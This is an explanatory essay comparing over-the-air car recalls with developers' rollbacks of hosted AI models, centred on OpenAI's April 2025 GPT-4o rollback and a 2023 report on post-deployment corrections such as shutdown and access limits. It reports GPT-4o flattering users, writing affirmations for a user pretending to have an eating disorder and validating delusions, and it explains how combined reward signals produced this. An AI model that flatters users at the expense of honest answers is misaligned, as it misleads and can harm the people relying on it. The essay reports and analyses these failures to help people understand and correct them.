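# Over-the-air fixes and hosted model rollbacks as product recalls

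## What a recall requires and what software delivery changes

Many cars can now receive safety fixes as software, which they download over a mobile network or the owner's Wi-Fi and install while parked. Tesla delivered a fix this way after its December 2023 recall over its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Similarly, a chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can replace a faulty version there, and users' next messages go to the replacement. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made the chatbot excessively flattering.

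Both cases serve some of the functions of a product recall, which is a maker's declared correction or removal of products already in use because they are unsafe or break a safety standard. US car law is a good place to see what a recall has to accomplish, because it spells out the maker's duties in detail and carmakers have already moved a good part of their recalls to software. The recalls of 2025 that makers remedied at least partly by sending software to the car covered 4,404,887 vehicles, about 15% of the 29,262,623 recalled that year, according to the *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees car recalls. Ford accounted for 2,365,332 of them and Tesla for 679,242, so the practice has spread well beyond electric-car companies. Some of the owners may still have needed a trip to the dealer,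 because the count includes recalls that software remedied only in part.

### Cars that update and models that stay on a server

An over-the-air (OTA) update is software that the maker sends to a product over a mobile network or Wi-Fi, without a workshop visit. Each product carries its own copy of the software, so a maker with a million affected cars has to replace a million copies, and each car needs power and a connection to receive the update.

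Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to calculate answers to users' requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights and offer a hosted model, which runs on servers operated by or for the developer. Users send requests to it and get answers back without having a copy of the model.

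A developer that hosts its product has server-side control, meaning it can change, restrict or switch off the product for its users from its own servers. A single change can alter what millions of people use without any of them having to install anything. But if someone else has a copy of the weights, replacing the hosted version does not change that copy.

### The steps of a US car recall

A recall starts when the maker or the government determines that a vehicle has a safety-related defect or fails a federal safety standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the government and the vehicles' owners. NHTSA, acting for the Secretary of Transportation, can also make this determination without the maker's agreement. It first publishes an initial decision, based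 on evidence such as its own tests or investigations. It then gives the maker and any other interested person a chance to argue that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety. If the final decision goes against the maker, NHTSA must order the maker to notify owners and remedy the problem.

Manufacturers start most recalls without being prompted by a regulator. NHTSA lists 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025 as ones it influenced, but those 102 covered 14.8 million vehicles, slightly over half of all vehicles recalled that year.

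The maker has five working days after the determination to tell NHTSA about a safety defect and may face civil penalties if it is late, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office. The filing is called a Part 573 report, after the part of the federal regulations that governs it. It identifies the recalled product, summarizes the safety problem and sets out the maker's plan for a free remedy, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

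The maker has 60 days from that filing to notify owners by first-class mail. The letter must describe the defect and the risk, explain how to get the remedy, and tell owners how to complain to the government if they do not get the remedy free. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the envelope to carry the words "SAFETY RECALL NOTICE" in capitals larger than the type of the address. If the final remedy is not ready in time, the maker sends an interim letter, then a second letter once the remedy is available.

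Under the U.S. Code, the maker of a recalled vehicle may repair it, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price less depreciation. If the maker chooses repair but does not do it adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price. The owner pays nothing, unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the recall notice. Dealers may not deliver a new car under recall until it is fixed.

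Finally, the maker reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for eight quarters and then once a year for three years. (Congress wrote this schedule into the statute in 2021; the older regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, still requires six quarters.) Each quarterly report gives the number of vehicles in the recall, the number repaired or inspected and found sound, and the number the maker could not reach, with separate counts for export, theft, scrapping and undelivered letters.

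In a recent Honda recall, the power steering software in certain Honda and Acura models could attempt to divide by zero, and a second programming mistake then switched off the steering assistance. LaCapria's *Honda recalls 635,808 vehicles over software that can cut steering assist* takes its chronology from the company's filing. Honda received its first report of the problem in November 2021. Its supplier identified the failure in August 2025, Honda reproduced it that December, and the company determined that a safety defect existed on October 22, 2026. It planned to notify dealers around October 30 and owners around December 14, well within the 60-day limit. The five-day limit runs from the determination and the 60-day limit from the filing, so neither covered the almost five years between the first report and the determination.

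Honda's remedy is new software that owners have to get from a dealer, which is still common. Boston 25 News' *Recall alert* (2026) describes a recall of 30,978 Toyota vehicles whose motor control unit can cut power at higher speeds, and dealers install the corrected software in those vehicles too. A maker can fix a software defect over the air only if the car has the equipment to receive the update and the maker has a way to install it safely in the affected component.

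### The owner has to act

Federal law does not require private owners to have a recalled car repaired, and NHTSA has no authority to force them, as its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) acknowledges. Under the U.S. Code, the maker's duty to provide the remedy applies "when the vehicle or equipment is presented for remedy". For a physical repair, someone has to read the letter, believe that it matters, make an appointment and give up the car for some hours.

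A lot of people don't. The standard measure is the completion rate, which NHTSA calculates as follows:

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{vehicles remedied}}{\text{vehicles recalled} - \text{vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable}} \times 100$$

A vehicle counts as remedied even if a dealer inspected it and found that it didn't need the repair. Suppose a maker recalls 100,000 cars, of which 10,000 turn out to have been scrapped, and repairs 54,900. The completion rate, which excludes the scrapped cars, is 61%, and 35,100 cars are still on the road with the defect.

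Of the light vehicles that the major makers recalled between 2010 and 2022, 61% had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. The annual figure ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. These percentages give larger recalls more weight.

NHTSA's newest average, 73.4% for the recalls of 2024, is higher, but probably too high. It covers all vehicle types, including heavy trucks and school buses. The agency counted only recalls with at least five quarters of reports, plus any that had reached 100% sooner. When a remedy comes late, owners are more likely to ignore the recall, and a late 2024 remedy would often leave too few reports for the recall to be counted, while a recall that finished quickly would be included. NHTSA left the 2023 and 2024 recalls out of its study of completion rates because they had not matured. The 61% is the safer baseline, though it rests on the manufacturers'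 own counts, which the agency says it cannot verify.

The age of the car is the strongest predictor of whether a recalled car gets repaired. Completion rates for the newest cars have generally been about 87%, and they fall as cars get older, change hands and stop going back to the maker's own dealers. The recall letter often goes to the wrong person. NHTSA reports that in older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address in a year, and that one manufacturer found around 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been getting its notices. Owners who do get the letter weigh the trouble of a repair against the danger as they see it. Inconvenience, a low sense of risk and shortages of parts came up repeatedly in the literature and interviews that GAO reviewed.

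Recalls with slower remedies also reach fewer vehicles. According to NHTSA, makers can expect to reach roughly 80% of the vehicles if a remedy is available within 60 days, but only about 50% if it takes a year. These are correlations, and recalls with slow remedies may differ in other ways. NHTSA's statistical model, which uses the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer and the delay, predicts the completion rate to within ten percentage points for only about three recalls in five. Much of what determines whether owners act is missing from the agency's data.

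Persistent outreach gets more recalled products repaired, but it takes much more effort. Air bag inflators made by the supplier Takata have caused 27 deaths and over 400 injuries in the United States. NHTSA required the affected carmakers to do far more than send the usual letter. They contacted owners at least monthly by mail, phone, email and social media, and told them about loaner cars, towing and repairs at home. GAO found that these efforts brought the completion rate to almost 80%. So even in the most intensive recall campaign the country had seen, about a fifth of the defective air bags that the makers could in principle still reach had not been replaced.

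Software delivery addresses this weakness. When a car downloads its own remedy, the manufacturer does not need the owner's current postal address, the owner does not need to set aside a morning for the repair, and no dealer has to wait for parts. NHTSA officials told GAO that over-the-air recalls have very high completion rates because owners must do very little. This is the officials' description, not a published measurement, but the explanation is plausible. Users of a hosted model do not have to do anything, because they have no copy to update.

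Software delivery does not remove every delay, because someone still has to find the fault and write the fix. Ford recalled 60,956 Transit vans over a control module that can freeze and shut off the trailer lights, and offered a choice between a dealer visit and an over-the-air update. It had identified the problem in August 2026 and expected the update to be available in January 2027, according to HeadTopics' *Ford recalls 60,000 Transit vans over software glitch that shuts off lights*.

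### Five questions for any remote fix

The completion rate measures only one of the things a recall has to do. The steps of the car recall suggest others, and a firm that can change its product remotely may do some of them easily and not attempt the rest. Five questions distinguish these requirements.

1. **Does the fix reach every copy?** For cars, this is what the completion rate measures. For AI models it depends on where the weights are and on which versions the developer keeps running.

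2. **Does it cure the defect?** A recall can reach 100% completion with a remedy that does not work. An update that installs correctly in every car may still leave drivers doing the dangerous thing it was supposed to prevent.

3. **Must the maker declare it?** A workshop recall is hard to hide, because the maker needs the owners to turn up. A firm that can alter its product overnight has no such need, and without a legal duty it could correct a dangerous fault and tell nobody.

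4. **Can anyone compel it?** Server-side control puts the switch in the developer's hands. Whether a government can make an unwilling developer use it is a matter of law, and for cars the answer is the order that follows NHTSA's final decision.

5. **What harm does it leave?** Honda's drivers had the steering fault for years before the company declared it. A fix, however fast, works from the moment it arrives, and people may already have been hurt, or have acted on what a faulty chatbot told them. Some may also have come to depend on the version that the developer takes away.

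## How a car update and a hosted model change are carried out

A carmaker and an AI developer both begin a fix by changing software and testing it. The carmaker's work after that takes longer, because it has to confirm that the new software runs in each affected vehicle, and some of those vehicles will be in underground garages with no signal.

### From the engineer to the parked car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called control units, which run functions such as the brakes or the rear camera. To change one remotely, engineers correct the source code and build it into a package that the control unit can run. After testing, the maker signs the package by using a secret key to compute a long number from the contents and attaching that number. The car holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone altered the package on the way,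 or it came from someone else, the check fails and the car does not install it. Spain's national cybersecurity institute recommends such checks before installation, and backups before and after it, in INCIBE-CERT's *New 2024 Cybersecurity Regulations for Vehicles* (2024).

The maker also has to work out which cars should get the package. Cars of the same model leave the factory with different hardware, and dealers replace parts later. VDA's *Recall Management Using Over-the-Air Updates* (2020), guidance from the German car industry association, illustrates the process with two invented recalls. In one, the maker recalls 200,000 cars to update their infotainment systems and gets five complaints in the first week because it had never checked the update against one version of the hardware.

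The package then goes onto a secure server that the cars can reach, as Texas Instruments' *Over-the-air software update process* describes. Makers often send the update to a small group of cars first and watch for problems before releasing it more widely. They may be less able to do this in a recall. VDA interprets US law as ruling out a recall in stages, so in its hypothetical US case the maker offers the update to all the affected cars at once.

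Each car downloads the update while it is being driven, and if the driver switches the car off, the download resumes on the next trip. The car must be parked before the update is installed, since the control unit usually needs to restart. In VDA's examples, the doors must be locked, the transmission in park, the ignition off and the parking brake on, and the battery must hold enough charge to install the update and start the car afterwards. The owner also has to agree, on the screen for each update or in advance through the terms of use, depending on the country.

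So an over-the-air recall can still depend on the owner accepting the update. In VDA's hypothetical US recall, 12,000 cars can receive the update over the air, and after six months 8,000 have done so. The maker concludes that it probably put owners off by telling them they would be without the car for an hour, when the installation took about 20 minutes. The industry's own recall specialists evidently expected some cars to miss the update because owners had to consent to it.

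Many control units have two areas of memory, each large enough for a full copy of the software. The unit keeps running from one area while it writes the new version to the other. It then checks the copy, restarts from the second area and tests itself. If the new version does not start properly, the unit goes back to the old version in the first area. Units with a single area have to overwrite the software they run on, so the car cannot be used during the update, and a power cut partway through can leave the unit without working software. When an installation succeeds, the car reports its new configuration to the maker, which marks the vehicle as repaired in its recall records. VDA wants workshops to have the same software from the first day, for cars on which the installation fails and for owners who decline the update.

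A failed installation can strand the vehicle. Volvo Trucks' service bulletin *No Start Condition After Over The Air Programing* (2025) explains that the control unit blocks the starter when it starts installing an over-the-air update. After a critical failure, the starter stays blocked and the engine will not crank until someone removes the block with Volvo's diagnostic software.

### Why a car often cannot go back

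Security rules often prevent a maker from undoing a faulty update by reinstalling the previous version. The old version still has a valid signature, so the signature check alone would let an attacker install it, and it may contain a security hole that the maker has since closed. Many control units therefore store the lowest version number they will accept. Security releases raise this number, and the hardware prevents it from being lowered. The unit then rejects any older package, even one sent by the maker.

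To restore the old behavior, the maker then has to take the old code, add the later security fixes and ship the result under a new, higher version number. This looks like a rollback to the driver, but the maker has to build, test and sign it like any other release. A well-designed unit raises the minimum version number it accepts only after the new version has started successfully. The unit can therefore return to the old version if something fails during installation, but not for long afterwards.

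### What UN Regulation No. 156 requires

The main international rule on vehicle software updates is UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force on January 22, 2021. It works through type approval, in which a public authority must approve a vehicle model before the maker may sell it. US makers instead certify their own compliance. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

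Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* requires an authority to examine the maker's update procedures before issuing a certificate, which lasts at most three years. The maker must be able to identify every software version of an approved system, find the vehicles an update is meant for, and confirm before sending it that it fits their last known configuration. For each update, the maker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed its tests. The maker must also determine whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. Under the UN working group's interpretation, an update that affects compliance needs a new approval, but a plain bug fix does not. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024) reproduces this interpretation for the equivalent Indian standard.

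After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able either to restore the previous version or to enter a safe state, which the regulation defines as a way of operating "without an unreasonable level of risk". (Volvo Trucks also uses the term "safe state" for its blocked starter.) The vehicle must have enough power to install the update and to recover if necessary. If installing the update while the car is being driven might be dangerous, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive it during the installation.

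Before the installation, the user must be able to find out what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it worked. The regulation doesn't address consent here. It also doesn't require the maker to tell the driver that an update is a recall; it lists this only as something the stated purpose "could include".

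These rules govern how makers send updates. Makers themselves test and record whether a particular update repairs the defect, although an authority can ask to see the records. INCIBE-CERT also suggests that makers consider calling cars in to a workshop for critical or more technical updates, despite the inconvenience. Many safety recalls would involve such updates.

### Changing a model on a server

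A new version of a hosted model is usually a new set of weights. For a large model, these can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a single running copy needs several specialized chips. The developer copies the weights to its data centers, loads them, and starts servers with the new version while the old version continues to serve users.

A program called a load balancer decides which server gets each request. Engineers typically send a small share of requests to the new version first, perhaps 1%, and compare its error rate, speed and user ratings with the old version's. If nothing looks wrong, they raise the share in steps until the new version handles everything. Carmakers stage their releases for the same reason, but engineers running a hosted model can lower the share again within minutes, as long as the old version is still loaded. If they have reassigned its chips, they have to find room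 for the old weights and reload them.

Most people use a hosted model through an app that requests it by a general name rather than by a dated version. The developer keeps a table that links the name to a particular version. When the developer links the name to a different version, every later request under that name goes to that version. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the version behind GPT-4o while ChatGPT's users still saw the same name. A business customer that has chosen a pinned (fixed and dated) version keeps using that version.

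The developer of a hosted model can return to the old weights at any time, provided it has kept them and its other software still works with them. It does not need a parked car, a charged battery or an owner's consent, and no minimum version number prevents the rollback.

Conversations already under way also move to the new version. A language model does not retain earlier messages between requests, so the app sends it the conversation so far with each new message. The replacement version therefore receives the faulty version's answers as input, and it may keep giving similar answers until the user starts a new conversation.

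### Levers that work faster than new weights

Retraining a model takes at least days, and even returning to old weights can take hours. A developer can edit the system prompt in minutes. It is a set of standing instructions in plain text, and the next request uses the new wording. An edit can change the model's tone, steer it away from a subject or have it refer people to a helpline. It cannot remove anything the model learned in training, and models follow instructions imperfectly, so a persistent user may still get the old behavior. An edit to a chatbot's prompt may also miss many of the people affected, because businesses that build their own products on the model usually write their own system prompts.

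A classifier, the smaller AI system that screens requests or answers, suits faults that show up as recognizable content, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer can make it stricter, or add one for a new danger, without changing the main model. It will then block some harmless requests, and people will look for wordings that get past it. It also cannot improve an answer. If a model gives slightly wrong medical advice or flatters its users, a classifier may not be able to detect the fault from a single answer.

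The developer can also switch off a feature around the model, such as web browsing, running code or drawing pictures. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after the chatbot produced historically inaccurate ones. The rest of the chatbot kept working. A feature switch is more dependable than a system prompt, because a model cannot use a tool that the server no longer offers. But everyone loses the feature, including people who had no trouble with it, and the model's written answers do not change.

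### Patches, rollbacks and cruder fixes

Tesla used several kinds of fix within two days in October 2021. Late on Saturday, October 23, it released version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of its driver-assistance software, to a limited group of owners. By the next morning, some of them were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), two of a car's chips could lose contact with each other when the car woke from certain standby modes. The neural networks that process the camera images then ran unevenly and could calculate negative speeds for other vehicles, which triggered the warnings and the braking.

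Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, it switched off collision warning and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening engineers had reproduced the fault and built a corrected version. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday Tesla decided to treat the matter as a recall.

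The return to earlier software was a rollback, and Monday's release was a patch. The advantage of the rollback was that Tesla could start it before knowing the cause. But a rollback also removes whatever the new version had improved, and it doesn't help if the old version has the same fault. A patch keeps the improvements but requires a diagnosis, and a hurried one can introduce new faults. Turning off the automatic braking also had a drawback, because until the patch arrived, those cars lacked a feature that prevents crashes.

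The recall covered 11,728 cars. *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (Posky, 2021) reported that 0.2% of them, or about 23 cars, still lacked the fix on October 29. Tesla said all of them had it by November 12. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes. This is about the best result a remote fix can achieve, but the cars belonged to people in an early access program for test software, who probably install updates more promptly than most owners.

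A restriction leaves the faulty software in place but keeps it away from the conditions where the fault matters. The robotaxi company Waymo used restrictions in two recalls in 2026. The first covered 3,791 of its automated driving systems. On faster roads, a car could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars operate and updated their maps. All the affected vehicles had this interim remedy by April 20, eleven days before Waymo filed its recall report. The permanent remedy was still under development on May 11.

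The second recall covered 3,871 systems whose software could take a car into a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid these zones, and that software was not ready as of June 17 either.

Waymo could act this fast because it decides where its cars go and had no owners to persuade. In that respect, its fleet is more like a hosted model than like privately owned Teslas. How well a restriction protects people depends on how well the company can define where it applies. A car can stay off freeways altogether, but areas affected by rain are harder to define, and a car could still encounter deep water in a place that neither the weather limits nor the maps covered.

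In a suspension, the maker switches something off for a time without replacing it. In April 2014 Nest, a household device maker owned by Google, suspended a feature of its Protect smoke alarm that let owners silence the alarm by waving at it. Nest had found in laboratory tests that other movements might also silence the alarm and delay a warning in a real fire. It stopped sales and turned the feature off remotely, while the alarm went on detecting smoke. Alarms that had never been connected to Wi-Fi could not receive the change, so Nest asked their owners to connect them. In May the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 440,000 alarms, with disabling the feature as the remedy. The feature was still off when Nest resumed sales in June. A company can also suspend a whole product, as happened to the hosted model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

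A manufacturer can also use an update to permanently disable a product. Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 because its batteries could catch fire, a defect that software could not repair. By December, customers had returned more than 93% of the US phones, and Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging. Mobile networks had to deliver the update, and Verizon at first declined to send it during the holiday travel season because some customers had no other phone to call for help in an emergency.

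Switching off access to a hosted model only suspends it, however long the shutdown lasts, because the developer can load the weights again. Disabling the model permanently would require deleting every copy of the weights.

### The 2023 list of deployment corrections

AI researchers worked out a similar set of tools before most of the cases in this field had happened. In *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that developers prepare ways to restrict a model after release, in case it proved dangerous in a way that earlier testing had missed. They placed the report in the context of a US Senate hearing that year, where witnesses had discussed how to recall dangerous AI models from the market.

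Their list has five groups of measures. A developer can block particular users or restrict access to approved ones. It can cap how often people use the model. It can limit the model's abilities, for instance by filtering its answers or shortening the text it can consider. It can forbid uses in which a failure would do great harm, or cut the model off from outside tools. Finally, it can shut the model down by withdrawing it from the market, cutting power to the servers or destroying the model.

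A developer can combine these measures and aim them at particular users, which is much harder with cars. In one of the report's imagined incidents, a company finds people using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company limits hourly requests for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

The list includes retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability, which is a patch, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that a common form of such training only steers the model away from dangerous answers and leaves the ability in place. They say little about rollback, mainly that it might not work and that the developer should then withdraw the earlier versions as well. They were concerned with catastrophic risks, and an older version of the same model may offer little protection against those. Rollback is best suited to a more common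 fault, an update that makes a product worse.

They also limited their proposal to models that the developer still controls. They called these restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models whose weights anyone can download.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list in a broader defense plan. It calls the 2023 work "our report", so it is not evidence that anyone else had taken up the idea. Developers' conduct is better evidence, as they have since used tools from most of the groups on the list. OpenAI announced in February 2024 that it had closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated hacking groups. Anthropic has run classifiers against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Every company limits the number of requests, though mostly to manage demand. Several of these tools were in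 use before 2023, so their use does not show that the companies were following the report.

Destroying a model is a less popular option. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

Companies had already shut down AI models before the list appeared. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its abusive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced made-up information. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that later withdrawals would be so easy, because hardly anyone had had time to build anything on Tay or Galactica. They expected companies to become more reluctant to withdraw a model once doing so would break other businesses' products.

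## OpenAI's rollback of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had far more users in April 2025 than Tay or Galactica ever attracted. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number at 500 million a week, and GPT-4o was their default model. The April update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of honest answers. OpenAI removed the update within days, but the version it restored was also somewhat sycophantic.

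### Five days in April

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished on April 25. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Users noticed right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports a more alarming case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

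OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge printed the old and new wording. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". OpenAI deleted that passage and added an instruction to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company intended the edit to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no figures on how well it worked.

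On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a Tuesday post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paid users would follow, hopefully the same day.

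The whole episode lasted about five days, roughly as long as a US carmaker has just to report a safety defect.

### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI starts each GPT-4o update from a model that has already learned to predict text. It first trains this model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and the training system scores the answers and adjusts the model to give high-scoring answers more often.

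The scores come from several sources, which OpenAI calls reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The model learns to give answers that get a high combined score, so its behavior depends on how much each signal counts.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the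 main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6. Three new signals all lean toward what users enjoy, and each gives the honest answer 5 points and the flattering one 9. If the developer adds just one of them and lets it count for 15% of the total, the honest answer still scores higher:

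$$\text{honest: } 0.85 \times 8 + 0.15 \times 5 = 7.55 \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.85 \times 6 + 0.15 \times 9 = 6.45$$

If the developer adds all three, they count for 45% together, and the flattering answer scores higher:

$$\text{honest: } 0.55 \times 8 + 0.45 \times 5 = 6.65 \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.55 \times 6 + 0.45 \times 9 = 7.35$$

A developer who tested the signals one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's explanation in detail because the company has not published the real numbers and some of its changes were not reward signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The role of memory is less certain, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of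 a broad effect.

Outside research makes the general mechanism plausible. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that human preference datasets of the kind developers use in training also rewarded sycophantic answers. A developer that trains on what people prefer has to counteract this tendency, as OpenAI's main reward signal had apparently done until April.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

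OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before releasing an update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas the people ChatGPT was flattering had no bad intentions.

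The A/B test, which compared a small group of users on the new version with users on the old one, also looked good. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Later experiments help explain this result. Cheng (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants on how people respond when an AI model affirms their side of a personal dispute. In one, participants discussed their own conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In both experiments, those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and less likely to say they should apologize. They were also more likely to say they would use the model again, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*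 reports that participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy. Flattery will therefore tend to look like an improvement in an A/B test that measures approval and return visits, and testing more users would make the result more precise without correcting the error.

The expert testers who try out each new model by talking to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned more clearly that the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had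 a specific description of the fault before it released the update.

OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account, agreed, and thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

OpenAI had also failed to meet its own standard. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those it wanted. The standard Adler had in mind was the Model Spec, which OpenAI wrote and can change, unlike the federal safety standards that apply to carmakers.

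### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version with more balanced behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times that it was a version from late March that employees called GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead identifies it as the version of November 20, 2024. The Times account is more likely to be right, because it draws on interviews with employees and fits OpenAI's statement that it had returned to the previous version. It also explains that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

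But GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. In March, Altman and other executives had already received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. GG came out only late that month, so some of those conversations may well have been with an even older version.

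The rollback therefore removed whatever sycophancy HH had added, along with any real improvements, but left the sycophancy already present in GG. OpenAI said at the time that it was testing further fixes. The larger correction came more than three months later, in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to challenge delusional thinking.

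### Measurements before and after

Nobody outside OpenAI can now run a proper before-and-after test of the update. That would require both the April 2025 version and the one OpenAI restored, and OpenAI never offered developers either as a pinned version. The newest pinned GPT-4o dates from November 20, 2024, before both, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Developers could once reach ChatGPT's current GPT-4o under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", but OpenAI removed that option on February 17, 2026.

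*ELEPHANT* is the most detailed independent measurement of sycophancy from that spring. It examines personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to compare with the model's, and defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Cheng and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4o, 3,027 open-ended questions about subjects such as relationships and loneliness, and compared the answers with ones that people had written. GPT-4o also judged the answers. Three human annotators checked 750 examples, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority more than 83% of the time on every measure.

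| What the answer did | Average of eight models | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Offered emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Used indirect or hedging language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggested only ways of coping or thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

Cheng and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 of these posts, the top commenter said the poster was in the wrong. The models still sided with the poster in 42% of these cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65% by model. For example, when a poster had left bags of trash hanging from a branch in a park after finding no bins, GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and blamed the park.

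GPT-4o was among the most sycophantic of the eight models. This result is weak evidence about the rollback because the study identifies the model by a 2024 technical description and may have tested a version older than both HH and GG. If it did, the result suggests that GPT-4o was already unusually sycophantic before the 2025 updates.

Developers and researchers usually test a model through its programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly. Most people use the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI adds its own system prompt and features such as memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applied the *ELEPHANT* measures to models in both settings and got different results, so API tests of GPT-4o may not reflect what ChatGPT users saw. Some of the measures may also be too broad, according to the study, because validation can be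 appropriate empathy.

The choice of test also matters. *Syco-bench* has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, favors ideas because they are the user's, or plays along with delusions. Models' scores on the four are only weakly related, so a new version could flatter less and still encourage delusions just as much.

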